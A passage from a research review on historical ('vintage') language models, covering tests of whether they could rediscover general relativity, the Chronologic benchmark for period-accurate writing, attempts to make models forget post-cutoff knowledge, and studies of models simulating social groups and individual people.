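The best-known proposal for a vintage model is to test whether it can make a discovery, rather than have it write a document. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea umană* (2026) reports that Hassabis likened the systems of the time to encyclopaedic experts without real creativity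 and expected AI with human-like reasoning in five to eight years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that later that year he shortened the forecast to two or three years and proposed the test again.

The idea of a test named after Einstein is slightly older. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes asking machines to reproduce celebrated human breakthroughs in general. It treats success as a strong sign of superintelligence, a more ambitious conclusion than Hassabis draws.

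This test makes Wentworth's request checkable, because the model has to produce a result that was found only after its training data ended. It also leaves out the question of who is writing, since the researcher can ask for a theory of gravity without dating the page 1915. Passing would therefore show that the model can make the discovery, but not that a prompt dated 1915 is a good way to get it.

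The cutoff year makes a large difference. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) scores theories by how badly they conflict with principles physicists have already confirmed. By the physics of 1900, general relativity would have scored very badly. In 1905 Einstein's special relativity introduced a maximum speed for signals, which Newton's gravity violates by acting instantly at any distance. By that standard, Newton's theory has at least two conflicts and general relativity almost none. A model trained on text up to 1911 therefore starts with a clear sign that something is wrong with Newton's gravity, while one trained on text up to 1900 would first have to discover special relativity.

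A modern model can't take this test, even if the theories are disguised. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters was given two rival explanations from an episode in science and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. With the original names, it was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed every term, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. It was still always right about relativity, because it could recognise the formula (1 − v²)<sup>−1/2</sup> whatever the terms were called. The experiment is small, but it shows how a model can seem to reason its way to a famous theory that it has only recognised.

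The nearest attempts so far are small vintage models with a focus on physics. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters. The page for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists further training on physics texts from before 1900, then on following instructions, and finally reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. It also notes that the standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues used the standard version in their surprise test, where its surprise rose as steeply after 1900 as Talkie's did after 1930. A model can therefore show a clear rise in surprise even when later text has leaked into its training data. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, which mention Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

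Neither model has derived relativity, and there was little reason to expect it. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models a set of difficult science questions for schoolchildren, most of which have four possible answers. GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent right, about what guessing would achieve. TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent and Talkie 35.6 per cent, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters got 51.6 per cent. When a model can't pass a school science test, its failure to derive relativity is no evidence about whether a vintage model could ever do so.

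### Too little data, too small a model, or the wrong kind of system

To see how much the training text matters, Levine and colleagues built a second model with the same design and computing budget as Talkie but trained it on the modern web. Talkie did worse than this model on average, though about as well on understanding language and handling numbers. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions. They suspect that poor transcription and differences in subject matter explain much of the rest, and both can be improved.

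For general relativity, the English-language training text is a further handicap. Einstein published in German, and two Italian mathematicians had set out the kind of geometry he needed in a French article of 1900. A physicist in 1911 could read these works, but a model trained on English books might know them only from summaries, if at all. Its failure could therefore be due to missing sources.

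Model size matters too. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of various sizes a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and then asked for new ones. The models solved some problems when given 100 attempts at each. In their best-known success, they wrote the decoding half of a simple cipher after seeing the encoding half, which required changing one plus sign to a minus. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the web did much better. But the vintage models improved slowly and steadily as they grew. The developers planned a much larger model for the summer of 2026 and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. Beyond that, growth becomes difficult because the supply of old text is fixed.

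In The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Tom Zahavy argues that language models are also limited in principle, because they can't invent a cause for which language has no template. He accepts that they can find patterns in data, derive consequences from assumptions, and pick the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does with symptoms. He even accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had to come up with those assumptions first, because no large body of puzzling measurements pointed to the theory.

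Zahavy identifies the hard part well but doesn't show that it is impossible. Some of Einstein's material was already in print by 1911, including precise measurements showing that gravity acts equally on all objects, whatever they are made of. It is hard to settle, just by describing Einstein's assumptions, whether they were a new combination of such pieces or something different in kind. A vintage model that found those assumptions would refute Zahavy's claim, but a failure by Talkie or GPT-1900 wouldn't support it, since those models also fail at tasks that everyone agrees language models can do.

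Zahavy's concession also implies that the test shouldn't give the model the assumptions behind the theory. A prompt suggesting that a person in a falling lift can't feel gravity supplies one of them, which leaves the model only the part that everyone already grants it can do. Rewards during training can give away the answer as well. If a judge who knows modern physics picks the best of 1,024 attempts, the choice can add up to ten bits of information about the right theory, and training repeats such choices many times. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on something that physicists in 1911 could have checked, such as whether the theory accounts for the small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since the 1850s.

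## Present-day models asked to write as people of 1831–1930

Any large modern model has been trained on a lot of nineteenth-century writing, so it doesn't have to make a prediction to write a letter from 1884. *Chronologic*, which Underwood and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether a prompt can make a model write as people did at the time, or whether the model writes as someone today imagines they did. It covers English-language writing from 1831 to 1930.

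### One question, several possible writers

The test has 866 questions, and nearly all the right answers come word for word from 187 texts of the period. These include diaries, trial records, newspapers, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books from Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. In 359 questions, the model fills in a missing phrase, clause or opening sentence. Another 273 ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue, the task closest to what users request. The remaining 234 test knowledge and reasoning, and sometimes the right answer is that nobody could have known. One asks, from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, for the main advantage of an antenna that didn't exist until the 1940s.

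Every question comes with a description of the writer, because people in 1876 differed as much as people do now. One question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Macaulay was the British official whose 1835 memorandum argued for English education there. The answer should be the one that Baman Das Basu, a physician and nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922, would have given. Basu wrote in his book that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College was founded long before Macaulay's memorandum.

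One wrong answer comes from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, which said that Macaulay's advocacy had "turned the scale" in favour of English. This passage and the correct answer are both genuine and sound like their period, so a model can't choose between them from a general sense of how people wrote under British rule and has to work out which one a nationalist historian would have written. Other wrong answers come from twenty-first-century sources and show when a model has fallen back on the present-day account.

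To guard against memorised answers, Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors. They also blanked out obscure names in 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. All 240 attempts failed. GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models on the test, wasn't one of the four models checked this way. But models mostly memorise books that people often quote on the web, and the team had left those out.

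### How the answers get their scores

When a model writes freely, it may use language from the wrong period, sound like a machine, or give an opinion that the person it is writing as wouldn't have held. *Chronologic* scores these failures separately.

Models imitating older prose can get small details of the language wrong. A medical textbook from 1888 says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model wrote that the "primary driver" of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960. It also suggests one cause among several, while the textbook names only one.

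Few readers would notice this, so the researchers trained a small language model to estimate when a passage was written. It is often more than ten years out on a single passage. They therefore compare each answer with real passages of similar length from within ten years of the requested date, and record where it ranks from oldest-looking to most modern-looking. If a model writes like the period, its answers should be spread evenly over these ranks. The score, called date fidelity, is:

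date fidelity = 100 × (1 − (W − W<sub>0</sub>) / (0.5 − W<sub>0</sub>))

W is the distance between the actual ranks and an even spread, and W<sub>0</sub> is the small distance that real passages show by chance. If W is below W<sub>0</sub>, the score is 100. If every answer looked more modern than all the real passages, W would be 0.5 and the score would be zero. With W<sub>0</sub> = 0.02 and W = 0.14, the score would be 75. A model also loses points if half its answers are too archaic and the other half too modern, even though its average error in years might be close to zero.

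A second small model estimates whether a person or a language model wrote the passage, and its score is called human authenticity. The team trained it on 29,000 real passages and on imitations by many models. It is right about 90 per cent of the time on imitations by models left out of the training data.

The researchers use Anthropic's Claude models to judge substance. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each answer with the real one, without labels showing which is which, and the answer passes if the model judges it at least as good. In trials with known answers, the judge accepted 2.7 per cent of bad answers and rejected about 4.2 per cent of good ones.

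The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage or dialogue, have no single right answer. Here Claude Sonnet 5 compares answers in pairs, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength θ for each answer, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

One question was what a US Army engineer would have said in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns on the coast. Two real answers scored 4.33 and 1.40, a gap at which the judge would prefer the stronger one about 95 per cent of the time. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 scored 1.34, practically level with the weaker real answer. GPT-4o's answer scored −1.65. It recommended keeping both kinds of gun "until rifled technology matures further", which Underwood and colleagues think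 probably lowered its score, because an engineer in 1861 couldn't be so sure that rifled guns would win.

A fitted curve then converts the strengths into scores out of 100, and GPT-4o's answer got 16. The researchers fixed the curve so that real answers score 90 on average. Without this adjustment, that average would have been between 33 and 65, so the level of the scores depends partly on this choice.

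The order of the models has better support. Six people judged 90 pairs of answers and agreed with the automatic ranking 69 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (67 per cent). If one model led another by ten points, a reader would prefer its answer about 55 per cent of the time. Leads of 11 points or more are statistically significant.

### What the models scored

| Model | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and reasoning | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
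|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, trained further on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
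| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| Talkie (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are tied on passages and dialogue, about 18 points below an average real answer. If readers choose between a real passage and a model's the same way they choose between two models' passages, they would prefer the real passage to GPT-5.6's about 59 per cent of the time. The results exclude Anthropic's models because Claude was the judge.

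Models have quickly become better at imitating the prose of a given period. In their earlier study, from 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o a passage from a book of 1905–1914 and told it to continue in the same style. An automatic judge dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty passages worked no better than showing it one. When asked for text from 1884, Astra usually produces text with an estimated date within four years of 1884.

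Yet Astra scores only 23.7 on human authenticity. The two scores are compatible because a passage can have the vocabulary and grammar of 1884 and still share habits with other machine-written prose. Talkie, the model trained on text up to 1930, also scores low, as does its base version, which had no modern chat training.

Further training on only 340 examples from 160 period books removes these habits. It raised GPT-4.1's authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 and its score for passages and dialogue by about ten points. But its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9, and it lost some points on knowledge. A model can learn to sound like a person of the period without getting better at working out what that person would say. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity score much weight.

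In another test, GPT-5.4 received the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the writer. Its score for passages and dialogue dropped from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model does use the description. But GPT-4.1 scored below 54.3 even with the right descriptions, which suggests that much of the score comes from understanding the question. A wrong description can also mislead the model, so a run with no description would show how much the right one adds.

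Nobody has measured how well present-day historians would do on this test. Underwood and colleagues would interpret historians' scores cautiously, because writing as somebody from 1861 isn't a normal task for people. The scores would still be useful, since a historian writing as Basu can only produce imagined text. If historians averaged 70, the best models would already roughly match specialists at producing imagined text from the period.

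### Preferring the real passage

For models whose probabilities are available, Underwood and colleagues also measured how often the model gave the real answer a higher probability than any wrong answer. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Missing text | Passages | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (base) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's twin, trained on the modern web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
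| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained further on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Talkie leads in every column. The comparison with its twin is the fairest, because the two have the same design and differ in their training text. Talkie's leading score on passages, 24.9 per cent, may still be little better than chance, because guessing between one real answer and three to seven wrong ones would succeed 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time. The models are close together on the researchers' preferred overall measure, which also takes the size of each probability into account.

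The Qwen models do worse than guessing on passages because they favour the modern-sounding alternatives. Other language models wrote some of these, and they tend to choose probable words, while real prose of the period contains many words to which a modern model assigns low probability.

A result from Grigorian and Yaghoobian's *TIMECAPSULE* (2026) seems to contradict this. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on British and American texts from 1800 to 1875 and measured its perplexity on Victorian prose it hadn't seen. Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better. Their model scored 37.6 and GPT-2 scored 68.8, but the modern Mistral-7B did best, at 16.5.

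The comparison is rough, because the models divide text into tokens differently and Mistral is much larger. Still, a modern model can predict Victorian prose well and yet assign a higher probability to a modern imitation of it. Perplexity on real text measures only how well the model predicts that text, so a low score doesn't show that the model would write like a Victorian. *Chronologic* compares the probabilities the model assigns to the real text and the imitation.

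The probabilities would be valuable to historians if they were reliable. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country or genre in the prompt. This might show when a custom spread, or whether novelists treated something as normal while it was still officially improper. They think no model is good enough for this yet. A fluent answer from Astra shows only that the model can find one suitable thing to say, so it can't replace reliable probabilities.

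Even good probabilities would describe the period's writing more than its people. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that historical language models represent surviving archives. *Chronologic* has the same limit because its answers come mostly from published books.

### Too much of the past

Underwood and colleagues found that the best models tend to err by exaggerating whatever differs most from present-day norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels wouldn't, and women are excessively pious. The old name for such fake archaic language is "Wardour Street" English, after a London street known for imitation antiques.

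This is how people write about a period from outside. A novelist today notices that Victorians were religious and puts religion into every conversation, while a Victorian had no reason to mention it unless it came up. *Chronologic*'s prompts are much more specific than "A letter by a Victorian", often naming the kind of book, the year and the author's profession. The added detail has reduced the exaggeration but not removed it.

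The models can often tell their own low-scoring answers from the real ones. The researchers showed each model the answers it had written that scored below 50, each next to the real answer. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer picked the real one 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 received four sentences about sleeves. Two came from an American ladies' magazine of 1871, one from an older British text, and one from a language model. It sorted all four correctly. Its main objection to the machine-written sentence was that it spent three clauses on a sleeve without naming the fabric or the type of sleeve, which a fashion writer would have needed to include so that readers knew what to ask for. The sentence also ended by praising the effect, whereas one of the real ones ended with a list of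 materials. Underwood and colleagues warn that such explanations are partly for show, so they may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

Language models can be much better at spotting chronological errors than at avoiding them. According to *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was between 91 and nearly 100 per cent accurate at judging whether statements about US presidents were chronologically possible. The same model scored only 44 on *Chronologic*'s passages and dialogue.

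It is less clear whether a model could use this ability to improve its own writing. In both of the team's trials, the model had real prose for comparison, but a user who asks for a letter from 1871 usually has none to offer. A fairer test would have the model write ten answers and choose the most authentic one without seeing a real answer. If the chosen answers scored clearly higher than the rest, the model could correct at least some of its own pastiche.

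### Telling a model to forget

Someone writing in 1861 also doesn't know what happens in 1862. The simplest way to imitate this is to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three models, with three kinds of question:

| What the model has to forget | Example | Average success |
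|---|---|---|
| A fact that the question asks for | Who is president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What is "TikTok", as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. Models usually answered 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so its wording gives no cue to leave the pandemic out. Two models trained to reason did better on such questions, with success rates between 48 and 72 per cent.

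Better instructions also help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had models restate the cutoff date and then recall a relevant fact with its year. On a filtered set of the same kind of question, this raised GPT-4o's share of right answers from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Telling it to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because the extra steps brought up the later events. Even with the best instructions, another model was wrong about one time in ten when asked whether a named event had ever happened.

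These tests detect a leak only when a model gives an answer that nobody could have given at the time. Forecasts can reveal subtler leaks. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some with outcomes that were probably in the training data and others with outcomes too recent to be included. The models still did much better on the earlier questions when told to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of their advantage on those questions. Human forecasters, who made their predictions before the outcomes were known, found the two sets about equally hard.

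Reasoning models kept a larger advantage than the others, although only about 1 per cent of their written reasoning mentioned anything after the cutoff. This seems to conflict with their better results on questions like the one about the Olympics. One explanation is that a reasoning model can notice an obvious trap and answer as someone who didn't know would, while its knowledge of the outcome still influences less obvious judgements.

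A period text can contain no later fact and still be wrong. A letter dated June 1914 might use only the words of its time but express more worry about a European war than people felt that month. The confidence in rifled guns in GPT-4o's text is a mistake of this kind. In their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues also saw a cruder mistake, where models wrote that something was not yet known in 1914. Such disclaimers appeared in up to a fifth of some models' answers. To measure the subtler kind, a researcher could generate 500 letters dated June 1914 and compare the share that mention expecting a war with the share among real letters from that month.

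### Whether it helps not to know

Based on their results, Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on how the past differs from the present, rather than from models that know nothing of the present. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who saw historical understanding as a meeting of two points of view, not a return to an uncontaminated past.

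Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that a modern model told to be Victorian has to avoid using what it has learned about aeroplanes, whereas theirs never learned about them. Their method depends on this ignorance, and they value even the model's mistakes as clues to how Victorians connected ideas. When prompted with "computer", their model wrote about an enlarged lung full of pus, which they attribute to a chain of associations from calculation to statistics of disease.

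This example is better evidence against their view. "Computer" was already an English word for a person who does calculations, so an educated Victorian could have answered sensibly. The model's text looks more like a fragment of a medical report. It may contain no later knowledge, but nobody in 1875 would have written it in reply.

A much larger vintage model might do better, but the *Chronologic* scores don't show whether it would. Talkie trails the leading modern models by nearly 40 points on passages and dialogue, but it is a small model made on a small budget. It beats Qwen2.5 72B, which has more than five times as many parameters, by almost 13 points, so period training seems to help considerably when the modern competitor is also weak.

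The modern English of the questions is probably not what limits Talkie's performance. When Luo and colleagues rewrote standard test questions to be set before 1800, other vintage models did better, but Talkie's results did not change significantly. Talkie does have trouble matching a particular date. Its answers to *Chronologic* looked 12.6 years too modern on average, perhaps because more of its training text comes from later decades. In *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, however, Benjamin Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860.

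Training a modern model further on old text is a cheap compromise. The 2025 study did it for $29.50, with about 200 passages. But *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on each period keep the periods apart better than a modern model trained further.

Which approach is better depends on what the text is for. A student who wants to hear how Basu might have argued will get more from GPT-6 Astra than from Talkie. A historian who wants to know whether the war of 1914 was foreseeable can't use Astra, however convincing its prose, because no one can tell how much of its answer is hindsight. A vintage model is safer for this, but Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after the cutoff may have got into theirs, where tests about events wouldn't detect them.

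### Two scholars and twenty passages

Grigorian and Yaghoobian also asked two English scholars to tell ten genuine paragraphs from ten written by their model. The genuine paragraphs came from authors such as Charles Dickens and Anthony Trollope and from parliamentary reports. One scholar recognised all the machine-written paragraphs, while the other mistook four of them for genuine. Both also misidentified between 40 and 50 per cent of the genuine ones.

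One scholar called a passage by Trollope "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected a passage by Dickens because of the phrase "brick-and-mortar", believing it dated from the 1990s. The same scholar accepted a machine-written paragraph about a country parish because it was "Boring as hell", even though it contained stray asterisks.

The scholars called a paragraph machine-made 25 times and were wrong in nine of those cases (36 per cent). They called a paragraph genuine 15 times and were wrong in four (27 per cent). They did better than guessing, but neither kind of verdict was reliable. The exact rates mean little because the test involved only two scholars and ten genuine paragraphs.

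Grigorian and Yaghoobian speak of a "crisis of authenticity", in which language models have unsettled the signs that scholars rely on to judge whether a text is genuine. Their study can't show this, because it has no comparison group of scholars who had never seen machine-written prose, or who didn't know that some passages were fake. People may always have been bad at spotting fakes. The specialists in Underwood and colleagues' 2025 study also found it hard to say whether a single passage could date from 1914, and often had to look things up. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric a writer of that time would have been.

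Specialists did better when they could compare answers. Given four answers to the same question, one of them real, other specialists picked the real one 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They picked the answer from a modern model further trained on period text 30 per cent of the time, GPT-4o's answer 10 per cent and its smaller version's 4 per cent. This is why *Chronologic* relies on comparisons between answers.

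A claim that a model's period prose "fooled the experts" therefore means little unless we know how often the same experts accept real period prose as genuine. A 60 per cent acceptance rate for the model's passages is poor if the experts accept 95 per cent of real ones, but excellent if they accept 55 per cent. Specific objections, unlike general impressions, can also be checked. For example, a search of dated nineteenth-century books would have shown that "brick-and-mortar" was already in use when Dickens wrote.

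## Present-day models asked to speak as members of a social group

When a model imitates members of a present-day social group, researchers can ask real members the same questions, which they can't do for GPT-4o's army engineer from 1861. Wang and colleagues asked members, and also asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They could then check whether a model's answers were closer to what members said or to what outsiders imagined members would say.

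### Insiders, outsiders and four models

The study used 16 labels for people living in the United States: three for race (Black, White, Asian), three for gender (woman, man, non-binary person), four for combinations of the two (such as Black woman), three for generation (Baby Boomer, Millennial, Generation Z) and three for disability (impaired vision, ADD or ADHD, no disability). For each label, 100 people who fit it answered as themselves and 100 who didn't fit it answered as they thought such a person would, for a total of 3,200 participants.

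The researchers used mid-2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a Black woman living in America" and collected 100 answers per question.

One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today. Others asked for views on political topics. For each set of labels, the researchers picked the two topics on which opinions varied most with those labels in survey data. There were also smaller tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive.

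Wang and colleagues deleted giveaway phrases such as "as a woman" from the answers before measuring similarity in six ways. Two measures count the words and word pairs that answers share. Two use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each method, one measure uses the average distance to all the human answers and the other uses the distance to the nearest one. The remaining two measures place every answer on a five-point scale, such as conservative to liberal, and compare the results.

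### Which answers sounded like outsiders

The question about life in America gives 24 comparisons, from four models and six measures. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of them when the label was "a White person", in 18 for a person with impaired vision, and in 16 for a non-binary person.

The political questions give 48 comparisons per label. The models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The paper singles out no other label as leaning toward the outsiders across all four models. The smaller tasks showed no lean because the labels hardly changed the answers.

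Asked for a view on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the crowds at the border or the faces of the people seeking entry. This shows how an answer can sound like an outsider's, since a blind person with opinions about immigration is unlikely to begin with what they can't see.

The counts show the direction of the differences but not their size, which may be small. With 100 model answers in each comparison, a gap as small as about 0.28 standard deviations counts as significant on the nearest-answer measures, the same size as the gap in tone between GPT-2's pandemic news and CBC's. The human insiders and outsiders often didn't differ significantly, and when the two groups say nearly the same thing, it matters little which one a model is closer to. The human groups differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but the models leaned more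 consistently for other labels.

Some of the participants probably used a language model themselves. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America for four of the labels and counted those that looked machine-written:

| Label | Insiders, out of 100 | Outsiders, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |

The researchers found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they left them in the data. Even a few could distort the nearest-answer measures, since the supposedly human answer closest to a model's may itself be model-written. The pattern is awkward for the study because women and non-binary people are among the labels that leaned towards outsiders, while men and Millennials are not. But four labels are too few to establish a link, and six or eight answers in 100 would affect the measures that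 use averages much less. There are no such counts for White people or people with impaired vision.

Even when a model's answers are closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members, they can differ from both. For the labels involving race, outsiders tended to overstate how hard life is for members of the group, and the models overstated it even more. This resembles the overuse of "thee" and "thou" in imitations of Victorian novels. Penn State describes a similar result from another study, in which a chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real respondents might mention one or two of these topics, but generally not all.

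### Text about a group and text by it

Wang and colleagues attribute the lean to how seldom people mention their own identity when they write. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant, for example, has little reason to say that she is blind. In the mixture formula, a label such as "a person with impaired vision" therefore shifts the weight P(c | prompt) towards people writing about the group, many of whom don't belong to it.

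The researchers suspect that the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders name more often than members do. White Americans seldom remark on their own race because they tend to see it as the norm, while other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't count who had written what in any model's training data.

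Names offer a partial test, because a name often appears above text that its owner wrote. The researchers replaced "a Black man" with Darnell Pierre or DeShawn Washington, and did the same for Black women, White men and White women. Names often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to the insiders' answers, except for Black men on Llama-2, but the two still didn't fully match. Names made less difference for White men and women.

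The explanation predicts this kind of improvement, but the instruction changed along with the label, from speaking from a group's perspective to speaking "exactly like" a named person, which may have contributed. A name also can't show that somebody is blind or non-binary, so it doesn't help with two of the labels for which answers leaned most consistently towards those of outsiders.

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave the model a whole life story instead of a label. They asked whether a model playing a Democrat or a Republican answers as party members do or as their opponents imagine. In one survey they used, people rated their own party about 1.6 points higher on traits such as morality and intelligence than members of the other party rated it.

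When the base model Mistral-Small received each respondent's party and other characteristics as a list of questions and answers, the gap was only 0.05 points in ratings of Democrats and 0.12 in ratings of Republicans. With long life stories, the gap rose to between 1.0 and 1.1, and another base model, Mixtral-8x22B, reached about 1.3.

Mistral-Small almost ignored the label when given the list. This differs from the failure that Wang and colleagues describe, because an outsider imitating a Democrat would at least have made the Democrat prefer Democrats. Kang and colleagues' result therefore shows that labels can be weak prompts even without assistant training, but it doesn't confirm that labels make a model write as an outsider would.

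Base models made up the life stories by answering open-ended interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Longer stories and the check for contradictions both brought the answers closer to real people's. The base models could therefore produce answers much closer to real partisans' than the label had produced. This means part of the problem with labels lies in the prompt, not in what the model has learned.

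### Less variety than real people

Wang and colleagues report a separate problem they call flattening. Even if a model's typical answer is right for a group, 100 of its answers may be much more alike than those of 100 members. This happened with all four models and for nearly every label and measure of variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on the five-point scale.

For example, in the models' answers, non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns. The non-binary participants described a more complicated situation, and one of them used both "he" and "they".

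Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, didn't make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. At a temperature of 1.4, its words became as varied, but only because it was writing nonsense, and its range of meanings was still narrower.

The penalty in pre-training is lowest when a model reproduces a group's actual split of answers. Suppose 70 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question and 30 per cent no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that gives it 95 per cent has an average penalty of 1.35 bits. The researchers blame the training penalty, which they say rewards a model for the most likely answer, but the pre-training penalty doesn't work that way.

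Assistant training is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues suggest it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Kang and colleagues found that base models kept a wider range of tone and opinion. Kang's team had GPT-4o play the partisans using a method that first summarises each life story. The average gap between the parties was fairly realistic, but answers within each party varied only about half as much as real people's.

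Later studies mostly agree about the loss of variety. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that the loss was uneven. Self-descriptions by non-binary characters were significantly less varied, while those by men were among the most varied. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) reports that simulated people with fixed profiles differ too much between groups and too little within them. Pew Research Center, which has experimented with simulated respondents but doesn't use them in its reporting, says they understate disagreement and tend to stereotype groups.

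A user who only wants a wide range of ideas doesn't need identity labels. In one of their tasks, Wang and colleagues asked models for possible harms of an app that rents out personalities. Prompts with short invented biographies, which included details such as a cat named George, usually produced the widest range of answers. Star signs also worked well with the model Wizard Vicuna.

### Simulating one person at a time

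A label leaves out almost everything that distinguishes one member of a group from another. Some researchers therefore give the model a large amount of information about one person and have it answer as that person. They call the result a digital twin.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used people's answers to more than 500 questions to build digital twins, which are language models asked to answer as a particular person. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. Accuracy was 100 per cent minus the average error as a share of the scale. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent, and a model given no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent. Giving the model fourteen demographic facts raised its score to 74.6 per cent, and giving it the full set of answers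 raised it only to 74.8 per cent.

The extra information helped somewhat in telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged 0.20, which is weak but higher than the 0.15 from demographic facts alone. The twins' average answer to a question was also off by about a third of a standard deviation, so asking ten real people would estimate the average about as well.

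Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults, who completed several surveys and a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers removed the tested questions from the model's input.

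| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
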